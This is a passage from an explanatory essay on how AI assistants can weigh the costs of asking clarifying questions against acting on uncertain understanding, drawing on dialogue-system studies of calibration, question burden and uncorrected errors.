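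AI assistants differ most from interpreters and translation machines in that they can take actions they cannot undo, such as some payments. Correcting a mistake afterwards can reduce the harm it does, but not when the mistake is one of these actions.

*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) goes further and treats permission as a fixed limit instead of another factor to weigh. An assistant that doesn't know whether it has permission may ask for it but may not act. Without this limit, an assistant could justify an unauthorised purchase whenever it expected the benefit to be large enough. The limit also protects the user when the assistant's estimate of the benefit is wrong.

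### Unknown costs and misplaced confidence

Researchers can measure the actual numbers in some settings. In *Making grounding decisions*, Skantze (2007) used recordings of 16 people talking to a system that guided them through a virtual city. He measured the drawbacks of each choice by the number of extra syllables that the user and the system would have to say.

If the system misheard a destination, such as a cash machine, the mistake cost about 262 syllables on average. If it misheard "two" in "I can see a two storey building", it cost only about 11, because many buildings have two storeys and the detail hardly narrowed down the user's position. Skantze's figures give these expected costs when the system is 80 per cent sure it heard correctly:

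| | Accepting what it heard | Asking the user to confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | 52 syllables | 8.5 syllables |
| "Two storey" | 2.3 syllables | 3.8 syllables |

The system should ask about the destination but not the building, although it is equally confident about both. Syllables would be a poor measure of the harm from a wrong payment or medical instruction, but many decisions need only a rough estimate. In the business example, open wording is best whether the harm from an error is rated 5 or 20.

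If the probabilities are unknown too, an assistant can choose the option whose worst case is least bad. Tang and colleagues use this approach, called minimax regret, to measure how much each missing fact matters. Suppose that booking a table for the wrong Friday means a loss of 10, while reserving both Fridays and cancelling one means a loss of 2. Reserving both limits the loss to 2 without having to estimate which date is more likely. But this method gives a remote possibility the same weight as a likely one.

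Poor calibration is a more serious problem because it affects the decision without anyone noticing. A system that estimates its chance of error at 4 per cent will calculate an expected loss of 0.4 from speaking and choose it over open wording, which has an expected loss of 0.9. If the true chance of error is 20 per cent, the expected loss from speaking is 2.0. Dong and colleagues found that their models were reasonably well calibrated when guessing animals but less so when diagnosing diseases, where a correct answer was worth ten times as much.

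Hoang and Axelrod's training improved calibration in translation, where they could compare the system's early decisions with its translation of the full recording. Developers of assistants can check confidence this way only if they find out what users wanted. Until they do this for a particular kind of task, it is safer to assume that the chance of error is higher than the model's estimate, especially before an action that cannot be undone.

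Users can misunderstand a question or answer it without thinking, so the assumption that asking removes all risk may not hold. If asking left a 5 per cent chance of error, and an error carried a penalty of 100, the expected penalty for asking would be 6.2, higher than for open wording or even waiting. Asking would have the lowest expected penalty only if the remaining chance of error were below 1.5 per cent. For a decision this important, it may be worth repeating the answer back to the user before acting on it.

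### Users who differ or have not decided

How much a question burdens someone depends on the person and the question. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) scores this burden as one point per question, plus up to one point if the question is hard to read and up to one more if it is unnecessary. For example, customers don't need to be asked to confirm their only order, but they do need to be asked about a replacement product, because only they can approve it. When people compared two conversations with the same number of questions, their judgement of which took more effort matched the score 75 per cent of the time.

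Limiting customer-service agents to between one and three questions reduced the burden on users by 36–73 per cent and preserved 86–94 per cent of the agents' success. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the user. Someone in a hurry may accept a slightly worse result, while someone buying an expensive flight may prefer to answer ten questions. Zhang and colleagues therefore report the value of attention at which a user would be equally happy with either policy. LookOut addressed this more directly by letting users set the values, or the two thresholds, themselves.

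Users who don't yet know what they want are harder to help. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies people who are still learning which options they like, and finds that an assistant that ignores this learning can do worse than no assistant. If someone tries one jazz concert, the assistant should not conclude that they prefer jazz.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a deeper objection to assistance games, that a person may have no fixed preferences to discover. The objection matters little for "next Friday", because the user almost certainly has a date in mind. It matters more for "help me choose a career", where the assistant's questions may influence what the user comes to want. The assistant can show the user what each choice would involve, but no answer can rule out error, because there is not yet a right choice to find.

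### Mistakes that nobody corrects

The case for acting first depends on someone noticing mistakes. Suppose an error causes a loss of 10 if nobody corrects it and 2 if the user does. The average loss per error is 3, as in the first column of totals in the business example, only if users correct seven out of eight errors. If they correct half, the average rises to 6. The expected loss is then 1.2 for speaking and 0.82 for open wording, so open wording becomes the better choice.

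Users may correct far fewer than half of a system's misunderstandings. Skantze's system sometimes repeated what it had heard before moving on, as in "Ok, a red building, can you see a tree in front of you?" When it had misheard, users left the mistake uncorrected 82 per cent of the time. He thinks many of them did not realise that the system was checking its understanding. A clearer statement, such as "I've assumed you mean the 12th", would probably work better, but an assistant still cannot take silence as agreement.

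Even users who notice a problem may not explain it. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, 19 people worked with a planning agent and could reject its plans. After a wrong plan, 43 per cent of their replies left out the fact the agent needed to fix it, compared with 7 per cent for a standard simulated user. Developers who test their assistants only on simulated users may therefore underestimate how hard mistakes are to repair.

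An assistant can reduce this risk by asking a specific question after a rejection, such as "Is the date wrong, or the restaurant?" A buyer who speaks no German cannot help an interpreter even that much, so nothing limits the harm from a mistake the interpreter doesn't notice.
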